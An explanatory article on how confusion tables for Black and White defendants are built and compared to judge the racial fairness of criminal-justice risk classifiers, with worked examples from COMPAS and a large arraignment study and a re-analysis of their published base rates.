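# Comparing confusion tables for Black and White defendants: what matching error rates show about a risk classifier's fairness

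## Risk classifiers and the proportions in a confusion table

A risk classifier is a statistical procedure that sorts defendants into classes, such as "re-arrested" and "not re-arrested", based on how earlier cases turned out. In the United States, officials consult these forecasts at arraignment (the defendant's first appearance before a judge), when setting bail, at sentencing, and when deciding parole. A wrong forecast can keep a harmless person in jail or free someone who goes on to commit a violent crime, so it matters whether the mistakes fall more heavily on one racial group. A common check tabulates forecasts against recorded outcomes separately for Black and White defendants, then compares the proportions that matched. Such comparisons became common after Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016), in *Machine Bias*, accused a commercial tool called COMPAS of bias against Black defendants,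 and its maker, Northpointe, defended it with a different proportion from the same kind of table.

Risk tools are now routine in many places. All 58 of California's trial courts use one before trial, according to the Judicial Council of California's *Report to the Legislature* (2026), and pretrial agencies there produced 191,381 risk reports between July 2024 and June 2025. Virginia uses one at sentencing to identify low-risk drug, fraud and larceny offenders who could be given an alternative to prison or jail. The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) lists 4,225 eligible cases in a year. The tool recommended an alternative in 49 percent of them, and judges followed about half of those recommendations. In *Parole in Perspective*, Wang (2025) looked at 35 states and found that most of their parole boards consult a risk tool or score. Boards often depart from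 the score, but ProPublica reported in 2025 that a new Louisiana law bars prisoners with a moderate or high score from parole hearings altogether.

### From past cases to a forecast

Some of these instruments are point scales that can be added up by hand and others are machine-learning programs, but developers build them in similar ways. They start with records of people whose cases are old enough to have a known outcome. Each record contains predictors, such as age, prior arrests and the current charge, and the outcome, which is usually a new arrest and so an imperfect record of crime. A fitting procedure finds the combinations of predictors that were associated with re-arrest. Developers use those combinations to estimate a new defendant's risk, and a threshold converts the estimate into a class.

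Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, describe a tool that classifies someone as "high risk" when the estimated probability of an arrest on parole exceeds .50. Virginia's instrument for sex offenders has a cutoff of 28 points. For offenders who score 28 or more, the state's sentencing guidelines always recommend prison and raise the top of the recommended range by 50, 100 or 300 percent, depending on the score.

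The training data are the cases used to fit the classifier. A flexible procedure will fit chance patterns in those cases as well as real regularities, which statisticians call overfitting, so its error rates on the training data are too low. To get accurate error rates, developers set some cases aside before fitting and count errors only on these test data. In *Almost Politically Acceptable Criminal Justice Risk Assessment*, Berk and Elzarka (2019) randomly split the records of 300,000 offenders arraigned in a large metropolitan area into equal training and test sets.

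Test data still come from the past. As Berk and colleagues point out, anyone who applies the error rates to next year's defendants has to argue that nothing important has changed in the statutes, the judges, the mix of offenders or the practices of police and lawyers.

### The two-by-two table

A confusion table, also called a confusion matrix, counts the test cases by recorded outcome in the rows and by forecast in the columns. Berk and colleagues label the four cells a to d. They use "positive" for the outcome that motivates the assessment, which here is a re-arrest, so a positive is bad for the defendant.

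| | Forecast: re-arrest | Forecast: no re-arrest | Classification error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-arrest recorded | a (true positives) | b (false negatives) | b/(a+b), the false negative rate |
| No re-arrest recorded | c (false positives) | d (true negatives) | c/(c+d), the false positive rate |
| Prediction error | c/(a+c), for forecasts of re-arrest | b/(b+d), for forecasts of no re-arrest | (b+c)/(a+b+c+d), the overall error |

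To show the arithmetic, Berk and colleagues invented a group of 1,000 women on parole:

| | Forecast: re-arrest | Forecast: no re-arrest | Classification error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-arrest recorded | 300 | 200 | .40 |
| No re-arrest recorded | 200 | 300 | .40 |
| Prediction error | .40 | .40 | Overall error: .40 |

Two proportions have the whole group as their denominator. The base rate is (a+b)/(a+b+c+d), or 500/1,000 = .50. An official planning next year's parole supervision would use it to estimate how many of these women police are likely to arrest again. The predicted class share for re-arrest is (a+c)/(a+b+c+d), which is also 500/1,000 = .50. A jail administrator would use it to estimate what fraction of the group judges may detain based on a forecast. The two proportions are equal in this example, so the classifier forecasts re-arrest as often as re-arrest occurs, but it often does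 so for women who are not re-arrested.

Classification errors are calculated along the rows, which group people by outcome, so nobody can be placed in a row until their outcome is known. The classifier had forecast a re-arrest for 200 of the 500 women with no recorded re-arrest, a false positive rate of .40. A defence lawyer would ask about this rate because it measures how often the classifier flags people who are not re-arrested. An advocate for crime victims would ask about the false negative rate, which is also .40 because the classifier had forecast no re-arrest for 200 of the 500 women who were re-arrested.

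Prediction errors are calculated down the columns. The classifier forecast re-arrest for 500 women and was wrong about 200 of them, so the prediction error for re-arrest is .40. A judge who sees an unfavourable forecast would want to know how often such forecasts are wrong. The error for forecasts of no re-arrest is also 200/500 = .40, and a parole board member about to release someone would want to know how often police re-arrest people with favourable forecasts. Berk and colleagues call both figures "conditional use error", because the forecast is what an official has when using the tool.

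The overall error is the number of mistakes of both kinds divided by the total number of defendants, which is (200+200)/1,000 = .40. A county choosing between two products would use it to see which one gets fewer cases wrong. The cost ratio is one count of errors divided by the other, c/b or b/c, and in this table it is 200/200, or 1 to 1. A legislator would use it to see how many false alarms the classifier produces for every re-arrest it misses.

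Every error in this invented example comes to .40, which makes it easy to mistake one proportion for another. People most easily confuse the false positive rate with the prediction error for re-arrest, since both have the same 200 women in the numerator. The false positive rate divides them by the number of women who were not re-arrested, while the prediction error divides them by the number who were predicted to be re-arrested.

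Changing the threshold makes the error rates differ from one another. Suppose the agency lowers it, so that 100 women move from a forecast of no re-arrest to a forecast of re-arrest, and half of them have a recorded re-arrest. The cells a, b, c and d become 350, 150, 250 and 250. The base rate is still .50, since the women's records have not changed, but the predicted class share for re-arrest rises to .60. The false negative rate falls to 150/500 = .30 and the false positive rate rises to 250/500 = .50. Forecasts of re-arrest are now wrong 250 times in 600, or .42, and forecasts of no re-arrest 150 times in 400, or .38. The overall error is still .40, because it counts a false alarm and a missed re-arrest as equally bad, and the 50 added false alarms offset the 50 fewer missed re-arrests.

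The cost ratio has changed to five false positives for every three false negatives. Berk and colleagues interpret such a ratio as showing how heavily the classifier weights each error, with the rarer error weighted more. In their example, with 20 false negatives and 60 false positives, one false negative is "worth" three false positives. This interpretation makes sense because an agency that considers a missed re-arrest worse than a needless detention will lower the threshold, which leads to fewer false negatives and more false positives.

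### Fairness criteria and their names

Judging fairness between groups requires comparing each proportion in one group's table, such as the false positive rate, with the same proportion in the other's. Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017) stress in the preprint of their paper that it does not matter for this purpose whether the false positive rate equals the false negative rate within one table, as it does in the table for the invented women. Each of the main fairness criteria requires one proportion, or a pair of them, to be the same in both tables.

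| Must be equal across groups | Criterion | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted class share | Statistical parity | Demographic parity |
| False positive rate and false negative rate | Equalized odds | Error rate balance; conditional procedure accuracy equality |
| Both prediction errors | Predictive parity | Conditional use accuracy equality |
| Cost ratio | Treatment equality | No common alternative |
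| Overall error | Overall accuracy equality | Accuracy equity (a related idea) |

There are so many names because they come from different fields. The computer scientists Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro use "equalized odds". The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova uses "error rate balance" for tools that apply a threshold to a risk score. "Accuracy equity" and "predictive parity" appear in the title of Northpointe's 2016 defence of COMPAS, and Chouldechova also uses "predictive parity". Berk and colleagues use the long names containing "conditional". Some of the criteria refer to accuracy where the table above has error, but accuracy is one minus the error, so if one is equal across groups, the other is too.

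Berk and colleagues apply predictive parity to both columns of the confusion table, the high-risk forecasts and the favourable ones. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes Northpointe's defence of COMPAS as covering only the people labelled high risk. A tool can pass that narrower test even if its favourable forecasts are wrong more often for one group.

"Equality of opportunity" can mean two different things in this setting. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) defines it as a weaker version of equalized odds that requires only equal true positive rates. The true positive rate is a/(a+b), or one minus the false negative rate, so when re-arrest is the positive outcome, this means equal false negative rates. Berk and colleagues, however, apply the criterion to the more desirable outcome, which for a defendant is staying free of arrest. With re-arrest still coded as positive,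 their definition requires equal false positive rates. Anyone who claims equality of opportunity therefore has to state which outcome they coded as positive.

The names for the prediction errors vary too. Some authors call the error rate for forecasts of re-arrest the false discovery rate and the error rate for forecasts of no re-arrest the false omission rate. Berk and colleagues avoid both terms because they come from statistical hypothesis testing and, in their view, a risk forecast doesn't test a hypothesis.

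Calibration is a related property that a confusion table cannot establish. A risk score is calibrated if, for example, about 37 percent of people with an estimated risk of .37 are re-arrested. As a fairness criterion, calibration must hold within each group. Checking it requires the risk estimates, but the table records only the classes. Berk and colleagues also use "calibration" more loosely, for a table in which the share of people predicted to be in a class equals the base rate, as it does for the women in the invented example.

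None of the five criteria requires equal base rates, because the classifier does not produce them. Berk and colleagues call meeting all five criteria "total fairness", and they expect to find it only in highly artificial simulations.

### Three or more classes

Many agencies need more than two classes because they want to distinguish a likely shoplifter from a likely assailant. Berk and Elzarka's classifier forecasts one of three outcomes after release: no arrest, an arrest for a non-violent crime, or an arrest for a violent crime. The confusion table then has three rows and three columns. The diagonal cells contain the correct forecasts, and the other six cells each contain a different kind of error.

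Classification error extends easily to a table with three outcomes. For each row, it is the number of people the classifier put in either of the two wrong columns, divided by the row total. Prediction error is calculated the same way for each column. The table therefore has three classification errors and three prediction errors, and Berk and colleagues also count three cost ratios.

A classifier with three outcome classes has no single false positive rate. Berk and Elzarka argue that the term makes no sense with more than two classes, because the classifier can get each recorded outcome wrong in at least two ways, and because calling one class "positive" and another "negative" leaves no name for the third. *Rule Generation for Classification* (2021) makes the same objection. An analyst can merge classes to get a single rate, but the rate then depends on which classes are merged. If any arrest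 counts as positive, the false positives are people with no arrest for whom the classifier forecast an arrest of either kind. If only a violent arrest counts as positive, the denominator also includes people with a recorded non-violent arrest, and forecasting a non-violent arrest for someone who was never arrested no longer counts as an error.

Classification error avoids this ambiguity but loses detail. Suppose a classifier is applied to 100 Black and 100 White defendants with no recorded arrest and gets 30 of each group wrong, a classification error of .30 for both. Among those 30, the classifier might have forecast violent arrest for 10 White defendants but 20 Black defendants, and non-violent arrest for the rest. Twice as many Black defendants as White would then wrongly receive the forecast most likely to keep them in jail. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group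 Assessment* (2026) criticises criteria that compare one misclassification rate per class because they can miss a systematic disparity within that rate.

The stricter alternative extends equalized odds to every cell. *Disparate Conditional Prediction in Multiclass Classifiers* (2022) defines it as requiring P(Ŷ = z | Y = y, G = g), the probability of forecast z for a person in group g with recorded outcome y, to be the same in all groups for every combination of y and z. *Blackbox Post-Processing for Multiclass Fairness* (2022) calls this term-by-term equality and gives recidivism as a case where it matters, with people sorted by whether they reoffend within one, two or three years or never. The shares in each row add up to one, so a three-class table has two free shares in each of its three rows. Checking equalized odds fully between two groups therefore takes six comparisons, rather than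 the two needed for a two-by-two table.

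## Building and checking the two tables: an example from 300,000 arraignments

Before comparing a classifier's errors for Black and White defendants, an analyst has to make a series of choices, and a mistake in any of them can produce a match or a gap that has nothing to do with how the classifier works. The usual order of work is:

1. Fix the outcome to forecast and the length of the follow-up.
2. Divide the cases at random into training data and test data.
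3. Train one classifier on the training data.
4. Set the cost ratio, by weighting the training cases or by moving the threshold.
5. Apply the finished classifier to the test data.
6. Separate the test cases by race.
7. Count the cases with each combination of recorded outcome and forecast.
8. Recompute every proportion on the margins from those counts.
9. Compare the row totals with base rates from another source.

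Berk and Elzarka printed the count in every cell of their tables, so a reader can carry out the last two steps without access to their data. The counts below come from drafts of their study dated October and December 2019, which contain the same two tables. They published the article in *Criminology & Public Policy* in November 2020. Its library record lists no correction, but anyone who relies on these counts should compare them with the journal's version.

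### Choosing the outcome and dividing the data

Magistrates had released everyone in the dataset after arraignments between 2007 and June 2015. Berk and Elzarka sorted these people by whether police arrested them again and, if so, for what. The boundary between violent and non-violent crime was partly a policy decision. The violent category includes a few offences that need not involve an assault, such as child pornography, because some criminal justice officials and other interested parties wanted them included. Moving those offences to the non-violent category would change the row totals in both tables.

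In *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Optimal Transport*, Berk, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2021) preferred arrests to convictions as a record of crime because most cases end in a negotiated guilty plea. The plea may reflect the lawyers' strategy more than what the defendant did, and race can also influence the bargaining.

The follow-up has to be the same length for everyone. Berk and Kuchibhotla (2020), in *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Conformal Prediction Sets*, followed what appear to be the same 300,000 people for 21 months after release. Someone released three months before the records end has had little time to be arrested again, and counting that person as "no arrest" makes the base rate too low. The analyst therefore has to leave out everyone released too late for a full follow-up, including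 people who were re-arrested early.

Collecting data over a long period gives more cases, but laws and practices may change in that time. Berk and Elzarka acknowledged that arraignments might have changed over the more than eight years their data covered. They kept all the years because, in other work, they had found that the pattern of risk changed little from one subset of years to another.

A comparison by race needs many test cases because its precision is limited by the number of people in the smaller group who have the rarest outcome. If 7 percent of White defendants have a violent re-arrest, a test set with 1,000 White defendants contains about 70 such cases. An error rate of .75 calculated from 70 people has a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of about five percentage points.

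The December draft lists 21 predictors: age, age at the first adult charge, and counts of earlier serious arrests, earlier sentences and current charges. Berk and Elzarka left out race, gender, juvenile arrests, and arrests for minor offences such as loitering, where police have more discretion. Race still has to stay in the file because the analyst needs it later to separate the test cases. An error in linking race to the other records can spoil the comparison even though the classifier never uses race.

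### Training one classifier

Berk and Elzarka used stochastic gradient boosting, a machine-learning procedure that builds many small decision trees in sequence. Each tree divides the training cases by yes-or-no questions about the predictors, such as whether the defendant is under 25. Each new tree gives more weight to cases that the previous one fitted badly. The procedure combines the trees to estimate the probability of each outcome and forecasts the most probable one.

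They first trained the classifier on Black and White defendants together, which is called pooled training, and later trained another on White defendants only. They applied the pooled classifier to each group's test data without refitting it, so every defendant faced the same rule. If the analyst has handled the data correctly, any difference between the tables must therefore come from differences in the two groups' predictors and outcomes. Training a separate classifier for each group would make a gap harder to interpret, because the rules could also differ.

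### Setting the cost ratio

A cost ratio reflects a policy decision about which mistakes are worse. Berk and Kuchibhotla point out that if officials do not make this decision, the classifier will still have a cost ratio, which may be far from the one they want. There are two common ways to set it.

The simpler way is to move the threshold. Suppose officials consider a missed violent arrest k times as bad as a false alarm, and the estimated probability of a violent arrest is p. A favourable forecast then has an expected cost of k × p, because it is wrong with probability p. An unfavourable forecast has an expected cost of 1 − p. The unfavourable forecast is cheaper when

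p > 1/(1 + k).

If the two errors are equally bad, k is 1 and the threshold is .50. If a missed violent arrest is eight times as bad, the threshold is 1/9, or about .11.

This formula minimises the weighted total of errors if the probabilities are accurate, but it does not guarantee eight false positives for every false negative in the resulting table. An analyst who wants that ratio has to try a threshold, count the errors and adjust the threshold. The analyst should do this with cases outside the test data, because tuning on the test data would make the final error rates less trustworthy.

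The formula is also poorly suited to gradient boosting. According to the December draft, boosting tends to produce probabilities too close to 0 or 1, even when it forecasts the classes well. A threshold of .11 on such a scale would not correspond to an actual risk of 11 percent.

Berk and Elzarka instead weighted the training data, so that each case with a certain outcome counted as more or less than one case when the classifier was fitted. For example, if 7.5 percent of people have a violent re-arrest and each of those cases counts eight times, violent re-arrests make up 39 percent of the weighted data. The classifier then forecasts violence more often, as it would with a lower threshold. The analyst adjusts the weights until the ratio of errors is close to the target.

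Berk and Kuchibhotla forecast only whether a defendant would be arrested for a violent crime, and they aimed for eight false positives per false negative. Their table for White defendants has 11,246 false positives and 1,527 false negatives, a ratio of 7.4 to 1. The classifier forecast violence for 28 percent of these defendants, although only 7.5 percent were re-arrested for a violent crime. Its forecasts of violence were wrong 85 percent of the time, and its forecasts of no violence were wrong only 5 percent of the time.

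Ratios rarely match their targets exactly. Berk and Kuchibhotla suggest that a ratio within about 10 percent of the target usually gives a similar table, and the later paper with Tchetgen Tchetgen widens this margin to about 20 percent. Neither paper reports a test of these rules of thumb.

The officials responsible for arraignments provisionally chose a ratio of 1 to 1 for every pair of outcomes in the three-outcome classifier. Under that choice, forecasting an arrest for a violent crime for someone who was never re-arrested is as bad as forecasting no arrest for someone who was later arrested for a violent crime.

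### The two tables

These are Berk and Elzarka's test-data tables after pooled training. The row totals are an addition, and the errors are as they printed them.

White defendants:

| Recorded outcome | Forecast: no arrest | Forecast: non-violent arrest | Forecast: violent arrest | Row total | Classification error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No arrest | 17,877 | 6,848 | 2,535 | 27,260 | .34 |
| Non-violent arrest | 6,454 | 7,593 | 2,062 | 16,109 | .53 |
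| Violent arrest | 1,859 | 1,779 | 1,234 | 4,872 | .75 |
| Prediction error | .32 | .53 | .79 | 48,241 | |

Black defendants:

| Recorded outcome | Forecast: no arrest | Forecast: non-violent arrest | Forecast: violent arrest | Row total | Classification error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No arrest | 38,178 | 14,301 | 5,098 | 57,577 | .34 |
| Non-violent arrest | 13,346 | 15,749 | 4,231 | 33,326 | .54 |
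| Violent arrest | 3,792 | 3,965 | 2,817 | 10,574 | .74 |
| Prediction error | .31 | .54 | .77 | 101,477 | |

The tables are nearly the same in every proportion. Berk and Elzarka report that the classifier predicted no arrest for 54 percent of White defendants and 55 percent of Black defendants. For both groups, it predicted non-violent arrest for 33 percent and violent arrest for 12 percent. The largest difference between corresponding error rates is two percentage points, for forecasts of violent arrest, and it favours Black defendants.

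Recomputing the margins from the counts reveals a few small mistakes and one larger one. In the table for Black defendants, the classifier misclassified 17,577 of the 33,326 people with a non-violent arrest, which is .53, not the printed .54. It misclassified 7,757 of the 10,574 with a violent arrest, which is .73, not .74. The predicted share for non-violent arrest rounds to 34 percent in both groups. None of this affects the comparison. The larger mistake is in Berk and Kuchibhotla's table for White defendants, which gives .47 as the share of violent arrests that the classifier missed. The counts show that it missed 1,527 of 3,502, or .44.

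The counts also show how close the classifier came to the 1-to-1 target. For each pair of outcomes, the ratio compares the two ways of confusing them:

| Pair of outcomes | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No arrest forecast as non-violent, against the reverse | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| No arrest forecast as violent, against the reverse | 1.36 | 1.34 |
| Non-violent forecast as violent, against the reverse | 1.16 | 1.07 |

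The classifier wrongly forecast violence for people who were not re-arrested about a third more often than it wrongly forecast no arrest for people who were re-arrested for a violent crime. With one weight per outcome, an analyst can adjust only two relative weights, so it may be impossible to bring all three error ratios to 1 at once. The ratios are similar for the two groups, as treatment equality requires.

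Berk and Elzarka concluded that there was "no manifest evidence of unfairness from this risk tool", and that racial bias in risk assessment is apparently not inevitable. In the December draft they suggested that the base rates of the two groups might be "sufficiently alike" to produce the match. They reasoned that because everyone in the data had recently been arrested, the two groups may resemble each other more than Black and White residents in general do.

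They limited their conclusion to this learning method, these provisional cost ratios, this tuning and these conventional measures. Small changes in the tuning can shift the proportions by several percentage points, although no large racial gap appeared when they retuned the classifier on new random splits. They warned that the two groups have different predictors, which could produce disparities under other settings. They also acknowledged that their "remarkably fair initial results" might have been an aberration.

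### Comparing the row totals with known base rates

The explanation about similar base rates is hard to reconcile with other figures in the same paper. Berk and Elzarka report that 7 percent of White defendants and 11 percent of Black defendants had a violent re-arrest. The December draft gives the ratio as 1.57 and describes Black defendants as more than 50 percent more likely to have such an arrest.

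The row totals of the two tables give a base rate for violent re-arrest of 10.1 percent for White defendants (4,872 of 48,241), rather than 7 percent, and 10.4 percent for Black defendants (10,574 of 101,477). The difference between the groups is therefore about 0.3 percentage points instead of four.

| Source of the base rates | No arrest (%) | Non-violent arrest (%) | Violent arrest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
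| White defendants, as stated | 58 | 35 | 7 |
| White defendants, table after pooled training | 56.5 | 33.4 | 10.1 |
| White defendants, table after White-only training | 58.4 | 34.3 | 7.3 |
| Black defendants, as stated | 56 | 32 | 11 |
| Black defendants, table after pooled training | 56.7 | 32.8 | 10.4 |
| Black defendants, table after White-only training | 56.2 | 32.5 | 11.3 |
| Whole dataset, as stated | 57 | 33 | 10 |

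This comparison is new arithmetic on the published counts. Berk and Elzarka do not mention the discrepancy in either draft.

Chance cannot explain it. The test data are a random sample of the whole dataset, so their base rates should differ slightly from the stated ones. For a true rate of 7 percent and 48,241 people, the standard error is

√(.07 × .93 / 48,241) = .0012,

or about 0.12 percentage points. The gap for White defendants is 3.1 points, more than 25 standard errors. Even if the stated 7 percent were 7.5 percent rounded down, the gap would be more than 20 standard errors. A random split would produce a deviation of just five standard errors less than once in a million tries.

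The stated base rates also have good support. Berk and Elzarka's tables from White-only training reproduce them, as the comparison above shows. So do Berk and Kuchibhotla's tables, in which 7.5 percent of White defendants and 11.3 percent of Black defendants had a violent re-arrest. The mistake is therefore more likely to be in the two pooled-training tables.

Both of those tables resemble the whole dataset, where the stated shares are 57, 33 and 10 percent. Dividing the test cases into two groups of the right sizes without regard to race would produce tables like these. That could happen by accident, for instance if a program reordered the test cases but not a separate list of race labels. There is no direct evidence of this, and the cause of the discrepancy is unknown.

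The counts do make some other explanations less likely. White defendants make up 32 percent of the people in the two tables, the same as their share of the dataset, so the groups are about the right size. The forecasts also seem to be matched to the right outcomes. Forecasting "no arrest" for everybody would be wrong for 43 percent of people, while the classifier's forecasts of no arrest were wrong for 32 percent of the White defendants and 31 percent of the Black defendants who received them. That advantage would have disappeared if a program had scrambled the forecasts.

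The weights used for the cost ratio can't explain the row totals either. If Berk and Elzarka had accidentally counted weighted test cases, a single set of weights would have multiplied the ratio of violent arrests to no arrests by the same factor in both groups. But compared with the later table, the ratio in the pooled-training table is about 43 percent higher for White defendants and about 8 percent lower for Black defendants.

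The later tables do not have the problem, possibly because they come from a different split of the data. They cover 180,990 people, well over half of the 300,000, although the paper describes equal training and test sets.

If the race labels in the pooled-training tables were wrong, the near-match is not evidence of fairness or unfairness. Each table would mix Black and White defendants, so the two would match even if the classifier made many more errors for one group, and the actual error rates for each group would be unknown. Berk and Elzarka also trained a separate classifier on White defendants only, and it forecast violence for 9 percent of White defendants and 16 percent of Black defendants. Those figures do not show what correctly labelled tables would have looked like after pooled training, because the classifier was different.

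Checking the row totals can also catch another mistake. Both drafts later describe those two percentages, 9 and 16, as the shares of White and Black defendants whom police re-arrested for a violent crime, but they are the shares predicted to be re-arrested. The row totals of the same tables give the actual base rates, 7.3 and 11.3 percent.

### Shuffling the race labels

An analyst with the individual records can test whether the race labels are related to the outcomes and forecasts. The analyst keeps each person's recorded outcome and forecast together, shuffles the race labels among the defendants, and rebuilds the two tables. Repeating this a thousand times shows how large the gaps between the tables tend to be when the labels are unrelated to the rest of the record.

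The base rate is the best place to start, because the analyst usually knows from other sources how much it should differ between the two groups. If those sources show a gap of four points but the actual labels produce no larger a gap than shuffled labels do, the actual labels are probably wrong. The error rates alone could not show this, because a classifier with equal error rates would also produce gaps within the shuffled range, even if the labels were correct.

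Berk and Elzarka's published counts are enough to calculate approximately what shuffling would produce. The violent-arrest rate in a shuffled "White" table would average 10.3 percent and would fall between 10.1 and 10.5 percent in 95 percent of shuffles. The published table's rate of 10.1 percent is just inside the lower end of this range, while the stated rate of 7 percent is far outside it.

Across all nine cells, the two tables differ slightly more than they usually would if the labels were completely random. A chi-square test, which measures how far the counts in the two tables depart from what a random division would give on average, produces a statistic of 20.6 with 8 degrees of freedom. Only about 8 in 1,000 random divisions would reach a value that high. Labels that were wrong for most people but not all could cause this pattern, but so could another kind of fault.

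Such a fault is easier to prevent than to diagnose. The analyst can keep race, outcome and forecast in one record and link files by a personal identifier instead of by row order. Comparing the groups on something other than the outcome also helps. Berk, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen found that the Black defendants in their data were somewhat younger on average and had more prior arrests for violence. If those differences vanish in the test data, the analyst should suspect the labels before looking at any error rate.

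### A faulty base rate in the COMPAS data

The way an analyst selects cases can also distort base rates. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found such an error in the data behind the best-known comparison of this kind, ProPublica's 2016 analysis of COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. Researchers had widely used the data to test fairness methods, and Barenstein believed nobody had pointed out the error before.

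ProPublica had scores for people screened in 2013 and 2014, and it collected their criminal records up to 1 April 2016. It was measuring re-arrest within two years, and the records did not cover two full years for anyone screened after 1 April 2014. It correctly dropped the people screened after that date who had not been re-arrested, but it kept those who had. Its two-year dataset of 7,214 people therefore included 998 re-arrested people who should have been dropped too.

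Removing them lowers the number of people with a re-arrest from 3,251 to 2,253 and the base rate from 45.1 to 36.2 percent. Barenstein published the counts by race before and after the correction. In the table below, a medium or high COMPAS score counts as a forecast of re-arrest, as it did in ProPublica's analysis.

| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
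| Number of people | 3,696 | 3,139 | 2,454 | 2,132 |
| Base rate | .51 | .43 | .39 | .30 |
| False positive rate | .45 | .45 | .23 | .23 |
| False negative rate | .28 | .28 | .48 | .49 |
| Prediction error, forecast of re-arrest | .37 | .45 | .41 | .51 |
| Prediction error, forecast of no re-arrest | .35 | .27 | .29 | .22 |

The false positive rates do not change, because they depend only on people with no re-arrest, and ProPublica had selected those people correctly. The false negative rates barely change, partly by luck. Among all the people with a re-arrest, 62 percent of the 998 extra cases had a medium or high score, compared with 63 percent of the others, so removing the extra cases made the row smaller without much affecting how it was divided between the columns.

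ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds after the correction. Among defendants who were not re-arrested, COMPAS gave a medium or high score to Black defendants almost twice as often as to White defendants.

The prediction errors, which Northpointe used to defend COMPAS, change considerably. Each column combines people from both rows, so removing people with a re-arrest raises the error rate for forecasts of re-arrest and lowers it for forecasts of no re-arrest. In the corrected data, more than half of the forecasts of re-arrest for White defendants were wrong. The gap between the groups' error rates for these forecasts grows from four percentage points to six, and the rate is still higher for White defendants. Northpointe had used ProPublica's data in its reply without noticing the problem, so its figures contained the same error.

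The overall base rate of 45 percent is a plausible re-arrest rate, so it might not have aroused suspicion on its own. Barenstein found the fault by comparing re-arrest rates according to when people entered the dataset. In each quarter from January 2013 to March 2014, between 35 and 38 percent of those in the two-year dataset were re-arrested within two years. In the next quarter the figure was 99 percent, and for the rest of 2014 it was 100 percent.

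## How base rates tie the proportions together

Barenstein's correction of the COMPAS data changed the prediction errors but not the false positive rates. Both results follow from arithmetic that holds for any classifier's two-by-two table. The same arithmetic limits which proportions can be equal in two groups with different base rates.

### Two identities

The four cells of a two-by-two table, written as shares of the group, add up to one, so three numbers are enough to determine them all, as Downey (2018) points out in a notebook that re-analyses ProPublica's data. The base rate, the false positive rate (FPR) and the false negative rate (FNR) will do. The base rate, p, divides the group into two rows, and each error rate then divides one row between the columns. With TPR for the true positive rate, which is 1 − FNR, the cells are:

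| | Forecast: re-arrest | Forecast: no re-arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Re-arrest recorded | p × TPR | p × FNR |
| No re-arrest recorded | (1 − p) × FPR | (1 − p) × (1 − FPR) |

Every other proportion is a sum or a ratio of these cells. Dividing the upper left cell by the lower left one gives the number of correct high-risk labels for each wrong one, which is the odds that such a label is right:

odds that a high-risk label is right = [p/(1 − p)] × [TPR/FPR].

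The first factor, the base-rate odds, is the number of people with a re-arrest divided by the number without one. The second, the likelihood ratio, is the rate at which the classifier flags people with a re-arrest divided by the rate at which it flags people without one. For the 1,000 invented women on parole, the base-rate odds are 500/500 = 1 and the likelihood ratio is .60/.40 = 1.5. Multiplying the two gives odds of 1.5 to 1 that a flagged woman has a re-arrest, which matches the 300 correct and 200 wrong labels in their table. Dividing the odds by the odds plus one converts them to a share, 1.5/2.5 = .60. This share is one minus the prediction error, and much of the literature calls it the positive predictive value.

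If only 20 percent of the women had been re-arrested and the classifier's two error rates stayed the same, the base-rate odds would be .25 and the odds that a high-risk label was correct would be .375. Only 27 percent of the high-risk labels would then be correct.

Similarly, in the right-hand column, the odds that a low-risk label is wrong are [p/(1 − p)] × [FNR/(1 − FPR)]. If the error rates stay fixed, a higher base rate therefore makes high-risk labels more reliable and low-risk labels less reliable.

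The second identity concerns the predicted class share, which is the sum of the left-hand column:

predicted share = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR = FPR + p × (TPR − FPR).

If nobody had a re-arrest, the classifier would flag a share of the group equal to the FPR. Each person with a re-arrest raises the expected number of flags by TPR − FPR. For the women on parole, the share flagged is .40 + .50 × .20 = .50. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) uses this relationship to study groups whose base rates change over time. If the error rates stay fixed, two groups with equal shares flagged this year will have equal shares flagged next year only if their base rates stay the same or the changes in them are in one exact ratio.

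### What cannot match when base rates differ

If both error rates are the same for Black and White defendants, the likelihood ratio (TPR/FPR) is also the same. The odds that a high-risk label is right then differ between the groups by a factor equal to the ratio of their base-rate odds. The shares of each group labeled high-risk differ by the gap in base rates times (TPR − FPR). For this reason, *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) warns that an analyst who looks only at these shares can mistake a difference in base rates for unfairness.

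Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, published the best-known version of the first point. Writing PPV for the positive predictive value, the first identity becomes

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates p, their false positive rates and false negative rates generally cannot both match. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) gives two exceptions, a classifier with no false positives and one with no true positives. If low-risk labels must also be equally reliable in both groups, the only exceptions are a classifier that is always right and one that is always wrong.

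Some pairs of criteria remain compatible. *Fairness Metrics* notes that false negative rates and positive predictive values can both match despite different base rates, provided the false positive rates differ. By the formula, the ratio of the false positive rates must then equal the ratio of the base-rate odds. A classifier that flags the same fraction of people in every row of both tables has equal error rates and equal predicted shares across the groups, but it is useless as a forecast.

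The identity can also be solved for the base rate:

p/(1 − p) = [PPV/(1 − PPV)] × [FPR/TPR].

If the error rates and predictive values all match, the recorded base rates must match too, apart from the exceptional classifiers. Published tables can be checked against this. Merging Berk and Elzarka's three outcomes into "violent arrest" and "anything else" gives true positive rates of .253 for White and .266 for Black defendants, and false positive rates of .106 and .103. With the base rates stated in the paper, 7 percent for White and 11 percent for Black defendants, those error rates would make forecasts of violence wrong 85 percent of the time for White defendants and 76 percent for Black defendants. The printed figures are 79 and 77 percent. A reader who knew the stated base rates could have suspected the tables from their margins alone, because a classifier this informative cannot have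 error rates and predictive values that all match so closely when one group's base rate is about one and a half times the other's.

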